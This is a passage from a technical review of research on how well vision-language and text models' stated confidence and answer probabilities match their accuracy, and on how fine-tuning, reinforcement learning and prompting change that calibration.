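Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, compared the stated confidence of three groups of VLMs. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, learned mainly from example answers and preferences. Text-reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write a long reasoning trace before they answer. The two visual-reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, can also work with images while reasoning. Each model was prompted to reason step by step and then give a confidence from 0% to 100%.

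| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | Text reasoning | 45.2% | 0.433 | 30.5% | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
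| Kimi-VL-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.492 | 28.3% | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |

MMMU-Pro has exam-style questions from many subjects, and MathVision has mathematics problems with diagrams. o3's calibration is clearly different from that of the other models, and its higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the expected calibration error, so o3's mean confidence on MathVision was at most 67%. o1 was 5 percentage points less accurate, but its mean confidence was about 96%.

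ECE doesn't measure whether o3's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones. The "visual reasoning" label explains less of the difference in calibration between models than the group averages suggest, since o4-mini has the same label as o3 but its ECE on MathVision was three times as high.

Xuan and colleagues also compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of similar size. The reasoning models tended to have slightly lower ECE, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning and reasoning-focused training can improve self-assessment. In other experiments that measured confidence by answer probability, written reasoning made calibration worse.

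Much of the improvement in the calibration of stated confidence comes from higher accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, Kimi-VL-Thinking's ECE was 0.059 lower than Kimi-VL-Instruct's, but its accuracy was 6.5 points higher, and both models' mean confidence was about 88%. On MathVision, o1's ECE was 0.088 lower than GPT-4.1's, and its accuracy was 8 points higher. The best evidence for a real improvement is that o1's ECE was 0.079 lower than GPT-4.1's at nearly equal accuracy on questions that require a model to apply what a lecture video taught.

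IsoBench presents the same problem as a picture or as text, such as a function drawn as a graph or written as a formula. The reasoning models kept their advantage with text but lost it with pictures, where o1 had a higher ECE than GPT-4.1 (0.265 against 0.216) and Kimi-VL-Thinking had a higher ECE than Kimi-VL-Instruct (0.462 against 0.411).

IsoBench also shows that most models lower their confidence only slightly when a picture makes a problem harder. On its mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures. It got 60% of the picture versions right, while its confidence stayed at roughly 96%.

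Xuan and colleagues propose a two-stage prompt as a remedy. The model first describes the picture and states its confidence in the description. It then solves the problem and states a confidence that takes the first one into account. On the picture versions of IsoBench, the prompt lowered ECE from 0.467 to 0.424 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.431 to 0.365 for the 72B model, but both models remained badly overconfident. About half of the larger model's improvement came from a 3.3-point rise in accuracy.

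### Size and prompting in medical questions

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested whether larger models or better prompts fix overconfidence. They asked eight open VLMs questions about images from three medical datasets. Some questions had fixed choices, such as yes or no, and others were open-ended. They estimated confidence mainly by sampling 20 answers to each question and measuring how often they agreed.

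| Model | Accuracy | Mean agreement confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 28 |

Every model was overconfident, and size had no consistent effect on calibration. Byun and colleagues made 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and the larger model was better calibrated in eight and worse in seven.

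Prompting did little better. Asking for step-by-step reasoning multiplied the number of generated tokens by 20 to 50 with little or no benefit. When models were asked to state their confidence, the only wording that consistently helped was a request for several candidate answers, each with its own probability. Dang and colleagues found similarly mixed results on general image questions. Step-by-step reasoning cut the ECE of Qwen2-VL-7B from 0.168 to 0.070 on one benchmark, but worsened the calibration of MiniCPM-V-2.6.

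### Platt scaling

Rescaling the confidence afterwards worked much better than prompting. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, here applied to the confidence $c$ itself and not to its log-odds:

$$c' = \sigma(a\,c + b).$$

The best slope $a$ and offset $b$ are those that give a set of marked answers the highest likelihood.

Suppose a VLM gives 95% confidence on 70 answers, of which 49 are right, and 80% on another 30, of which 12 are right. The success rates are 70% and 40%, so its ECE is 0.295. A logistic function with a slope of 8.35 and an offset of −7.09 maps 95% to 70% and 80% to 40%, which reduces ECE on these answers to zero but leaves AUROC at 0.63.

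The medical results follow this pattern. Byun and colleagues fitted the curve on part of the data and tested it on the rest. For the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on fixed-choice questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. The best prompt lowered the open-ended figure only to 0.356.

Ordinary ECE may slightly understate the error. Most of an overconfident model's answers fall in the top few bins, leaving the others nearly empty, so Byun and colleagues prefer *adaptive calibration error* (ACE), which uses bins with equal numbers of answers. ACE is still about 0.10. The table gives the results for stated confidence on open-ended questions.

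| Model | ACE before | ACE after Platt scaling | AUROC before and after | AUROC with hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.363 | 0.095 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.352 | 0.102 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.539 | 0.104 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

On fixed-choice questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was even lower, between 0.52 and 0.60. A doctor could trust these models' average confidence after Platt scaling but would still have little idea which answers to check.

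Improving the ranking of answers by confidence requires new information. Byun and colleagues add a *hallucination score* $h$, which is high when the answer does not seem to depend on the image. They compute it by sampling ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, then comparing how much the meanings vary in each set. The corrected confidence is $\sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$, with $a$, $b$ and $d$ fitted to answers marked as correct or incorrect. A few dozen marked answers gave most of the benefit, and parameters fitted on one medical dataset mostly worked on the others.

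The hallucination score raised the AUROC of stated confidence by about 10 points on average on open-ended questions. It was unreliable on fixed-choice questions, where the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" worked better. Both measures came from the VLMs' own outputs, so those outputs contained information about errors that was missing from the models' stated confidence.

### When two signals disagree

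Dang and colleagues compared answer probability, which they call "instinct", with stated confidence, which they call "reflection", in seven VLMs on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored each signal separately and examined individual answers to show how the two diverge. In some cases, a model gives the right option a 90% probability, but its stated confidence is below 60%. In others, its stated confidence in a wrong answer is 100%, even though it gives another option a higher probability.

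On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, answer probability distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did in all seven models. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.46 to 0.78 for stated confidence. The order can reverse on harder questions. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-4B's answer probability had an AUROC of 0.32, and its stated confidence 0.78.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-4o's precision-recall scores for answer probability on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, imply an accuracy of about 21%, but the paper lists 68%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConBench, the same calculation gives 78%, but the listed accuracy is 50%. This discrepancy casts doubt on the model's AUROC of 0.36 for stated confidence on ConBench. The broad pattern on MMBench is more reliable because it holds across models whose figures are consistent.

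Dang and colleagues also fit a logistic model that combines the two signals with a measure of their agreement. The combined score usually improves calibration, but not always discrimination. For InternVL3.5-8B on MMMU-Pro, it had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.419 for the better single signal, but AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60, a drop that ECE does not measure.

Closed models did better on stated confidence. On MMBench, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of about 0.04 to 0.06. But newer or more capable models are not necessarily well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 frontier language models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser.

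### Confidence as the image disappears

A benchmark rarely shows how much usable information an image contains. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, controlled this by adding artificial fog to 1,000 photographs. They drew a red box around an object and asked which of four things it was, so guessing gives 25%. In their fog model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

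$$t = e^{-3.912\,z/V},$$

where $z$ is the distance to the object and $V$ is the visibility, both in metres. Half of the photographs have a typical depth of more than 13.8 metres. At that distance, 42% of the light gets through when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and only 0.1% at 7.8 metres.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B. The last column comes from a separate prompt with a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

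| Image | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Chose "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| Fog, 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| Fog, 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% |
| Fog, 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| Fog, 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |
| Blank grey | 26% | 82% | 90% | 85% |

The model stated 90% confidence about an object in a blank grey rectangle. Telling it to give a low number if the image was unclear didn't help. With that instruction, its stated confidence was 96% in the thickest fog.

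Discrimination failed much later than calibration. The AUROC of answer probability was 0.98 at 62.5 metres and 0.89 at 15.6 metres, then fell to 0.53 at 1.95 metres. The last figure is to be expected, because a model that can see nothing is right only by luck, and no signal can predict which guesses will be right. Such a model should give every answer a confidence of about 25%.

Fitting Platt scaling only on clear photographs would not solve this, because the model got 99% of those right and the data would contain almost no errors to learn from. Fauzan and Surya therefore advise against relying on answer probability without calibrating it at the relevant visibility.

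The model's use of the "cannot tell" option shows that its outputs respond to the missing information, but how often it abstains depends on the option's wording. At 7.8 metres, it chose "cannot tell" 85% of the time but "I don't know" only 53% of the time. On yes/no questions about the same objects, it almost never abstained, and in the thickest fog it answered "No" nearly every time with almost 100% confidence.

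Qwen3-VL-4B's stated confidence fell from 95% to 61% in the thickest fog, while its answer probability stayed at 84%. SmolVLM2-2.2B's answer probability fell with its accuracy, but the model was already underconfident on clear images. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) found that two other small VLMs stated nearly constant confidence on degraded photographs, although their answer probabilities could still be used to detect errors.

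### What differences between models can show about training

In the medical survey, the Qwen3-VL models, whose training included RLVR, had the largest gaps between agreement and accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to these gaps, since a right-or-wrong reward is predicted to raise agreement more than it raises accuracy.

Comparing Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT cannot show how one training stage affects how often repeated samples agree. The three families also have different language models, vision encoders, pretraining data and fine-tuning examples, any of which could change the agreement rate. With only three families and so many differences, no statistical adjustment can isolate the effect of one stage. Comparing sizes within a family doesn't help either, because it varies the size and not the training stage.

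The model groups in Xuan and colleagues' survey also do not isolate reinforcement learning, because Xuan and colleagues define text-reasoning models as often enhanced by reinforcement learning or instruction tuning. The two visual-reasoning models come from one company, which has not published enough detail for outsiders to explain their better calibration.

Surveys can still provide counterexamples to simple claims about how reinforcement learning affects calibration. LLaVA-NeXT, a 2024 model family trained by instruction tuning without reinforcement learning, was overconfident by 21 to 28 points on the medical questions, so a VLM can become badly overconfident without RLVR. OpenAI trained o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, yet its stated confidence was among the best calibrated in any of these surveys. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it rewarded accurate confidence directly.

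## Comparisons of the same model before and after each training stage

Comparing checkpoints of one model from before and after a training stage avoids the main weakness of surveys, because the architecture and pretraining data stay the same. Most of these comparisons use text-only language models. They show that SFT on labelled examples of a task can greatly improve calibration on that task, but that models mostly stay overconfident after further reinforcement learning. The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Few studies start from a model that has had no reinforcement learning.

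### GPT-4 and LLaMA-7B

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew attention to the effect of post-training on calibration with two plots. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, the ECE of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. OpenAI compared only the pretrained and post-trained models, so the plots don't show whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused the increase.

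In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the training stages of LLaMA-7B, an early open text model, separately. They fine-tuned it on instructions with example responses, then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that a second model scores highly. The second model learned from responses ranked by GPT-4 instead of people. Zhu and colleagues measured ECE on ordinary text, factual names and MMLU.

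Most of the damage to calibration came from fine-tuning. It was worst with Alpaca, a set of machine-generated examples, and milder with conversations written by volunteers. It tended to grow with each of three passes over the data, as expected from overfitting. On MMLU, the model trained on the volunteers' conversations was better calibrated than the original LLaMA after one pass, but its calibration then quickly worsened.

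Zhu and colleagues found no significant further harm after three passes of RLHF, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. LoRA had prevented most of the damage during fine-tuning, so it may have masked an effect of RLHF. They also rewarded preferred responses rather than correct ones, as RLVR would.

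### Three objectives on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong* has the cleanest comparison of training objectives. Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a text model, on the same 35,000 examples with SFT, GRPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one.

The table gives averages over seven tasks. In four of them, the model chose a label, and its confidence was that label's share of the total probability on the allowed labels. In the other three, it answered trivia questions or solved arithmetic problems, and its confidence came from P(True), the yes/no self-check.

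| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO's averages show no decline in the reliability of confidence from the starting checkpoint, although the paper's abstract describes both GRPO and DPO as degrading it. With GRPO, average ECE fell by 0.028 while accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points, so higher accuracy could explain nearly all of the improvement in ECE. DPO did reduce AUROC, most of all on the arithmetic problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629.

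Average AUROC stayed flat after GRPO because two opposite changes offset each other. Mean AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.778 on the four labelling tasks and rose from 0.822 to 0.851 on the three tasks that used the self-check. It probably rose on the self-check tasks because the training data included self-check questions, and GRPO rewarded the model for answering "yes" or "no" correctly. The reward for those questions depended on the model's judgement of an answer, so this part of the training was not plain RLVR.

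The trivia results show what models learn from a right-or-wrong reward for self-assessment. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten equal groups. The table compares some of the middle groups for three of the models.

| Model | Share of answers right in group | Mean confidence in group |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 34% | 98% |
| After GRPO | 44% | 1% |
| After GRPO | 67% | 96% |
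| After SFT | 44% | 46% |
| After SFT | 64% | 64% |

A yes/no reward is highest on average when the model replies "yes" if an answer is more likely right than wrong, and "no" otherwise. GRPO moved the point where the model switches from "no" to "yes" close to this 50% threshold. The model learned whether an answer was more likely right than wrong, but its confidence barely reflected how far that probability was from 50%, as expected with a linear reward.

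SFT with the log score on the same kind of question produced graded confidence that closely followed the success rate. On trivia without supporting documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 while accuracy dropped from 54.2% to 52.5%, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement.

However, this SFT was unusual because the examples included the model's own right and wrong answers, labelled "yes" and "no", so maximum likelihood fitted its confidence to its own success rate. Instruction data such as Alpaca contains no such labels, which probably explains much of the conflict with the LLaMA study, in which fine-tuning made calibration worse. Xie and colleagues also trained on examples from the same seven benchmarks they used for testing, so their result doesn't show that SFT would calibrate a model on unfamiliar tasks.

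The difference matters in a system that Xie and colleagues built, which looks up documents whenever confidence in a trivia answer is below a threshold. With the starting checkpoint, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, which gives an engineer much finer control over how often the system looks up documents.

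### What the answer token measures

Yaldiz and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO in three Qwen3 text models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 common-sense questions or 500 content-moderation decisions, then tested it on the same dataset and on a related one. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe". The table averages the results over the three sizes and four test sets.

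| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| After SFT | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| After GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |

GRPO gave higher accuracy than SFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but SFT gave lower ECE in all 12. After GRPO, mean ECE was nearly the same as the 14.0% error rate, which suggests almost 100% confidence in every answer. The improvement in ECE over the starting checkpoint again came from higher accuracy.

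To find out why the decision token is so confident, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that the model had answered with near-certainty and replaced each reasoning trace with one from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. It still gave that answer close to 100% probability, because the decision token was copying the conclusion of the text before it.

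This diagnosis weakens the comparison between the two objectives because the SFT models answered directly, while the GRPO models reasoned first. If the decision token copies whatever the trace concludes, its probability should be close to 100% in any model that reasons first, whether or not it had reinforcement learning. Separating the effect of the objective from that of the reasoning would require an SFT model that also reasons or a GRPO model that answers directly. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the probability of an answer token after a reasoning trace is a poor measure of uncertainty about the answer.

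Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy trains the decision token separately. If the answer is right, the target is 100% on that answer. If it is wrong, the target is an equal split among the $K$ options. When a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones and a share $p$ of them are right, the best probability under this scheme is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

With two options and a 60% success rate, the formula gives 80%, so some overconfidence is built into the target. The method still lowered mean ECE from 0.133 to 0.085 and kept GRPO's accuracy.

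### Confidence along the reasoning trace

If the last token is uninformative, the reasoning tokens may carry more information. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same pool of mathematics problems. One copy learned by SFT from a stronger model's correct reasoning traces, another by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, and a third by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own traces and learns to match the stronger model's probabilities at every token.

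Their confidence measure looks at the $k$ likeliest candidates for the next token:

$$c_\ell = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}_k}\log p(v\mid s_\ell).$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the text so far and $\mathcal{V}_k$ is the set of candidates. When one candidate has almost all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, so $c_\ell$ is high. The measure can rank problems or responses, but it has no ECE because it is not a probability.

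Li and colleagues checked whether the model's confidence before it wrote anything predicted which problems it would solve. They also had the model write many full responses to a problem, then took one majority vote among all the responses and another among only the most confident 10%.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
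| After SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| After GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| After on-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The voting result is the best sign in these studies that reinforcement learning can improve discrimination. Filtering by confidence barely helped the starting checkpoint but added an average of 5.4 points after GRPO. The filter compares attempts at the same problem, so it helps only if the better attempts get higher confidence, and a learned success rate for that kind of problem could not produce this gain. More than four-fifths of the average gain came from two contests with only 30 problems each, although accuracy also rose from 83.2% to 86.7% on a set of 500 problems.

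Before reasoning, the GRPO model's confidence was worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.255 on the 500-problem set. Li and colleagues interpret this as a weaker ability to judge difficulty, but an AUROC so far below 0.5 means the signal is reversed rather than absent. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745, slightly better than the distilled model's 0.734. The first token's confidence may depend mostly on which stock opening the model uses for easy and hard problems.

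The models also differed in where in the trace confidence distinguished right from wrong responses. In the GRPO model, right and wrong responses had similar confidence at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the distilled model, wrong responses had higher confidence than right ones towards the end. The gap was steadier in the SFT model, so its confidence was useful for stopping bad attempts early. On one contest, stopping low-confidence attempts raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% with 30% of the tokens.

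Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, report an apparently opposite result for GRPO. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a checkpoint without instruction tuning, and compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses. Training raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model became more overconfident and less able to distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

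The rise does show sharpening, but a narrower gap between right and wrong responses doesn't establish a loss of discrimination. Suppose right responses have an average log-probability of −0.30 and wrong ones −0.50 before training, and training divides every response's log-probability by five. The averages become −0.06 and −0.10, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.04, but the ranking of responses doesn't change and neither does AUROC. Reporting AUROC for each checkpoint would show whether discrimination fell.

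The study's more informative experiments vary the model's entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many possible next tokens. An entropy bonus reduced overconfidence, and an entropy penalty increased it. In a separate run, Jin and colleagues adjusted the bonus to keep entropy near its starting level, and the model did better on a contest set than with ordinary GRPO. At least on that test, the model could become more accurate without losing entropy.

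### A study in which post-training helped

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that post-training improved ECE and AUROC for every confidence signal they tried. They tested 80 text models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, including six sizes of Qwen3 in both pretrained and post-trained form.

The signals were stated confidence, response probability and hedging. Response probability was the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the response, including the explanation. A second model scored hedging from phrases such as "probably". The results are more mixed when averaged over the six sizes.

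| Signal | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained | AUROC, pretrained | AUROC, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.445 | 0.397 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Response probability | 0.356 | 0.410 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Hedging | 0.307 | 0.302 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Part of the conflict with earlier work comes from the choice of confidence signal. The ECE of response probability got worse at all six model sizes, which contradicts the paper's summary but matches the GPT-4 plots. Stated confidence improved on both ECE and AUROC at all six sizes.

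Higher accuracy explains less than half of the improvement in the calibration of stated confidence. Mean accuracy rose by about 2 points, while ECE fell by nearly 5. This is clearest in the 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy barely changed after post-training (from 52.6% to 52.9%), while its ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.370 and its AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.691.

The prompt is harder to rule out as a cause of the difference. It asked for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a strict format, which a pretrained model has had little training to follow. Tao and colleagues discarded responses they could not parse, an average of 17% across all models and up to about 5,000 of 12,032 for the smallest Qwen3, so the two versions of a model may have been scored on different questions. Post-training may also have taught the models how people use a confidence scale without improving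 their ability to detect their own errors. Giving the pretrained models a few worked examples in the prompt would help test these possibilities.

The result is also weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning, because Qwen's developers report that they made the post-trained versions of these six sizes mainly by distilling larger models. The larger models had been trained with reinforcement learning, but the smaller ones learned by imitating their output. The AUROC gains are evidence against the claim that all post-training makes confidence less informative, but they do not show what RLVR would have done to the same pretrained checkpoints.

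### A vision-language model before and after RLVR

In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct before and after plain RLVR training on about 106,000 mathematics, science and logic problems. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers warned in the prompt that confident errors would be penalized, although plain RLVR does not use the confidence score.

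The table shows each result before and after RLVR on four sets of questions with images. MMMU has college-level exam questions, MathVista and MathVision have visual mathematics problems, and LogicVista has visual logic puzzles. The last column adds ECE to accuracy. The sum equals the model's mean confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is otherwise an upper limit on mean confidence.

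| Benchmark | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Approximate mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 47.3% to 52.0% | 0.571 to 0.525 | 0.381 to 0.417 | 85% to 94% |
| MathVision | 24.2% to 24.6% | 0.508 to 0.512 | 0.680 to 0.738 | 92% to 98% |
| MathVista | 54.3% to 61.4% | 0.623 to 0.595 | 0.284 to 0.304 | 83% to 92% |
| LogicVista | 36.8% to 46.7% | 0.541 to 0.522 | 0.493 to 0.495 | 86% to 96% |

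ECE rose on all four benchmarks, although accuracy rose too. The change in ECE on LogicVista is too small to be meaningful by itself, but accuracy there rose by 10 points. ECE would have fallen by about 0.10 if confidence had stayed the same, so confidence apparently rose by about as much as accuracy.

The same calculation explains the model's results on text. After RLVR, ECE on held-out problems like those used in training fell from 0.448 to 0.285 because accuracy rose by 21 points. Mean confidence apparently rose too, from about 90% to 95%. In the medical GRPO experiments, accuracy also rose sharply and ECE fell, while stated confidence stayed at 100%.

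Evidence for a loss of discrimination is weaker. AUROC fell on three benchmarks and rose very slightly on MathVision. LogicVista has only 448 questions, so chance could produce a drop of 0.019. Yang and colleagues averaged three runs, but all three used the same questions, so averaging doesn't remove this sampling error. The starting checkpoint's stated confidence was also barely informative, so RLVR had little discrimination to reduce.

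In the same study, stated confidence also rose in a text-only Llama model, from at most 51% to about 92% on held-out problems of the type used in training. Random drift may have contributed. When training reinforces whichever confidence numbers happen to accompany good answers, rare numbers can disappear, and the most common one is the most likely to replace the others. In an overconfident model, that number is near the top of the scale. This is a conjecture. If it is correct, models that start with a different most common number should end with different values.

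The RLVR training data contained no images, so the experiment shows how reinforcement learning on text affects a VLM's confidence about pictures. Training on images could have a different effect, since the model would be penalised for visual errors as well as reasoning errors.

Yang and colleagues also trained the model in two ways that target confidence directly. One was SFT on confidence labels derived from the starting checkpoint's success rate over ten attempts at each question. The other was their own method, C3RL, which adds two terms to the correctness reward. The first adds 0.1 for a right answer with confidence above 5 or a wrong answer with confidence of 5 or below, and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. The second uses the same ten attempts, adding 0.5 for a right answer to a question the starting checkpoint always got wrong and subtracting 0.5 for a wrong answer to one it always got right.

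| Benchmark | SFT accuracy | SFT AUROC | SFT ECE | C3RL accuracy | C3RL AUROC | C3RL ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 36.8% | 0.651 | 0.095 | 53.0% | 0.655 | 0.096 |
| MathVision | 18.1% | 0.613 | 0.083 | 27.9% | 0.627 | 0.290 |
| MathVista | 45.2% | 0.702 | 0.091 | 62.2% | 0.682 | 0.074 |
| LogicVista | 30.6% | 0.578 | 0.092 | 44.6% | 0.596 | 0.158 |

SFT brought ECE below 0.10 on every benchmark, even though the benchmarks differ widely in difficulty and the training data had no images. It also lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points compared with the starting checkpoint. C3RL kept the accuracy gains of RLVR and improved both confidence scores, but its calibration varied more between benchmarks.

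C3RL's good ECE is somewhat surprising because its reward encourages the model to choose the correct side of the threshold but does not favor 7 over 10. For example, if an answer has a 70% chance of being right, confidence levels of 6 and 10 both earn an expected bonus of 0.04. The graded confidence values must therefore come from the model's earlier behavior or from side effects of training.

### The missing baseline

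Several of these studies have the same baseline problem as the medical experiments, whose "base" checkpoint had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The table lists the training each starting checkpoint had already received, according to the studies and the models' developers.

| Study | Starting checkpoint | Earlier post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | None |
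| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None |
| Tao and colleagues | Qwen3 pretrained checkpoints | None |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Includes GRPO |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Qwen3, apparently the post-trained release | SFT, distillation or reinforcement learning |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT, DPO and GRPO |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | SFT and DPO |

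A comparison that starts late can miss much of the change. In the earlier example of unreadable dials, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 raised the probability of the likelier answer from 60% to 92%. A second round with the same reward, using the trained model as the new reference, multiplies the odds by $e^{2}$ again and raises the probability to 98.8%. A researcher who saw only the second round would miss the first round's 32-point rise, report a rise of 7 points, and conclude that reinforcement learning has a mild effect.

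A plausible reason why GRPO changed so little in the experiments by Xie and colleagues and by Yaldiz and colleagues is that both began with models that were already highly overconfident. The starting point also matters for the claim that SFT after reinforcement learning restores calibration. SFT improved on the starting checkpoint, but without a measurement from before the original reinforcement learning, it's unclear how much of the improvement was recovery and how much was new.

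Yang and colleagues' VLM is a better starting point than Qwen3-VL because its developers describe training it with SFT and DPO but not RLVR. However, DPO reduced AUROC in Xie and colleagues' text experiment, so it may already have affected the VLM's confidence. Comparing the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL would not provide a baseline from before reinforcement learning either, because both versions have already undergone it.

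Developers often build a VLM by attaching a vision encoder to an existing language model, which may already have been through instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. A VLM checkpoint labeled "pretrained" can therefore contain a post-trained language model, so researchers need to check the training history of both the encoder and the language model.

InternVL3.5 has a more suitable series of checkpoints, one saved after each of its four training stages. Its developers compared the stages by benchmark accuracy, which doesn't show whether confidence changed. Dang and colleagues measured confidence in only one version of InternVL3.5-8B.

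Running the same image questions through all four checkpoints would separate the effects of the stages much better than existing comparisons do. For multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, the probabilities of the option letters would provide a confidence measure at every checkpoint, including the pretrained one. Stated confidence could be added from the SFT checkpoint onwards. Computing AUROC separately on questions where correctness did not change between checkpoints would then show whether the confidence signal itself had become less informative.

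## Experiments on how written reasoning changes confidence

Reinforcement learning can change a VLM's confidence by changing the weights that turn a given text into an answer, and by changing the text itself, since RLVR teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Researchers can study the effect of the text without training a model by having one model answer the same questions with and without written reasoning. In these experiments, reasoning made answer probability much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but usually made agreement confidence better at it.

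The most thorough experiment on VLMs is by Welch and colleagues. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, with and without a prompt to think step by step. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a variant that reasons without being asked to. The questions came from MathVista, the vision-only part of MMMU-Pro, OK-VQA (which needs outside knowledge) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (which asks for the breed of a cat or dog, so reasoning should help little).

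### The prediction rejection ratio

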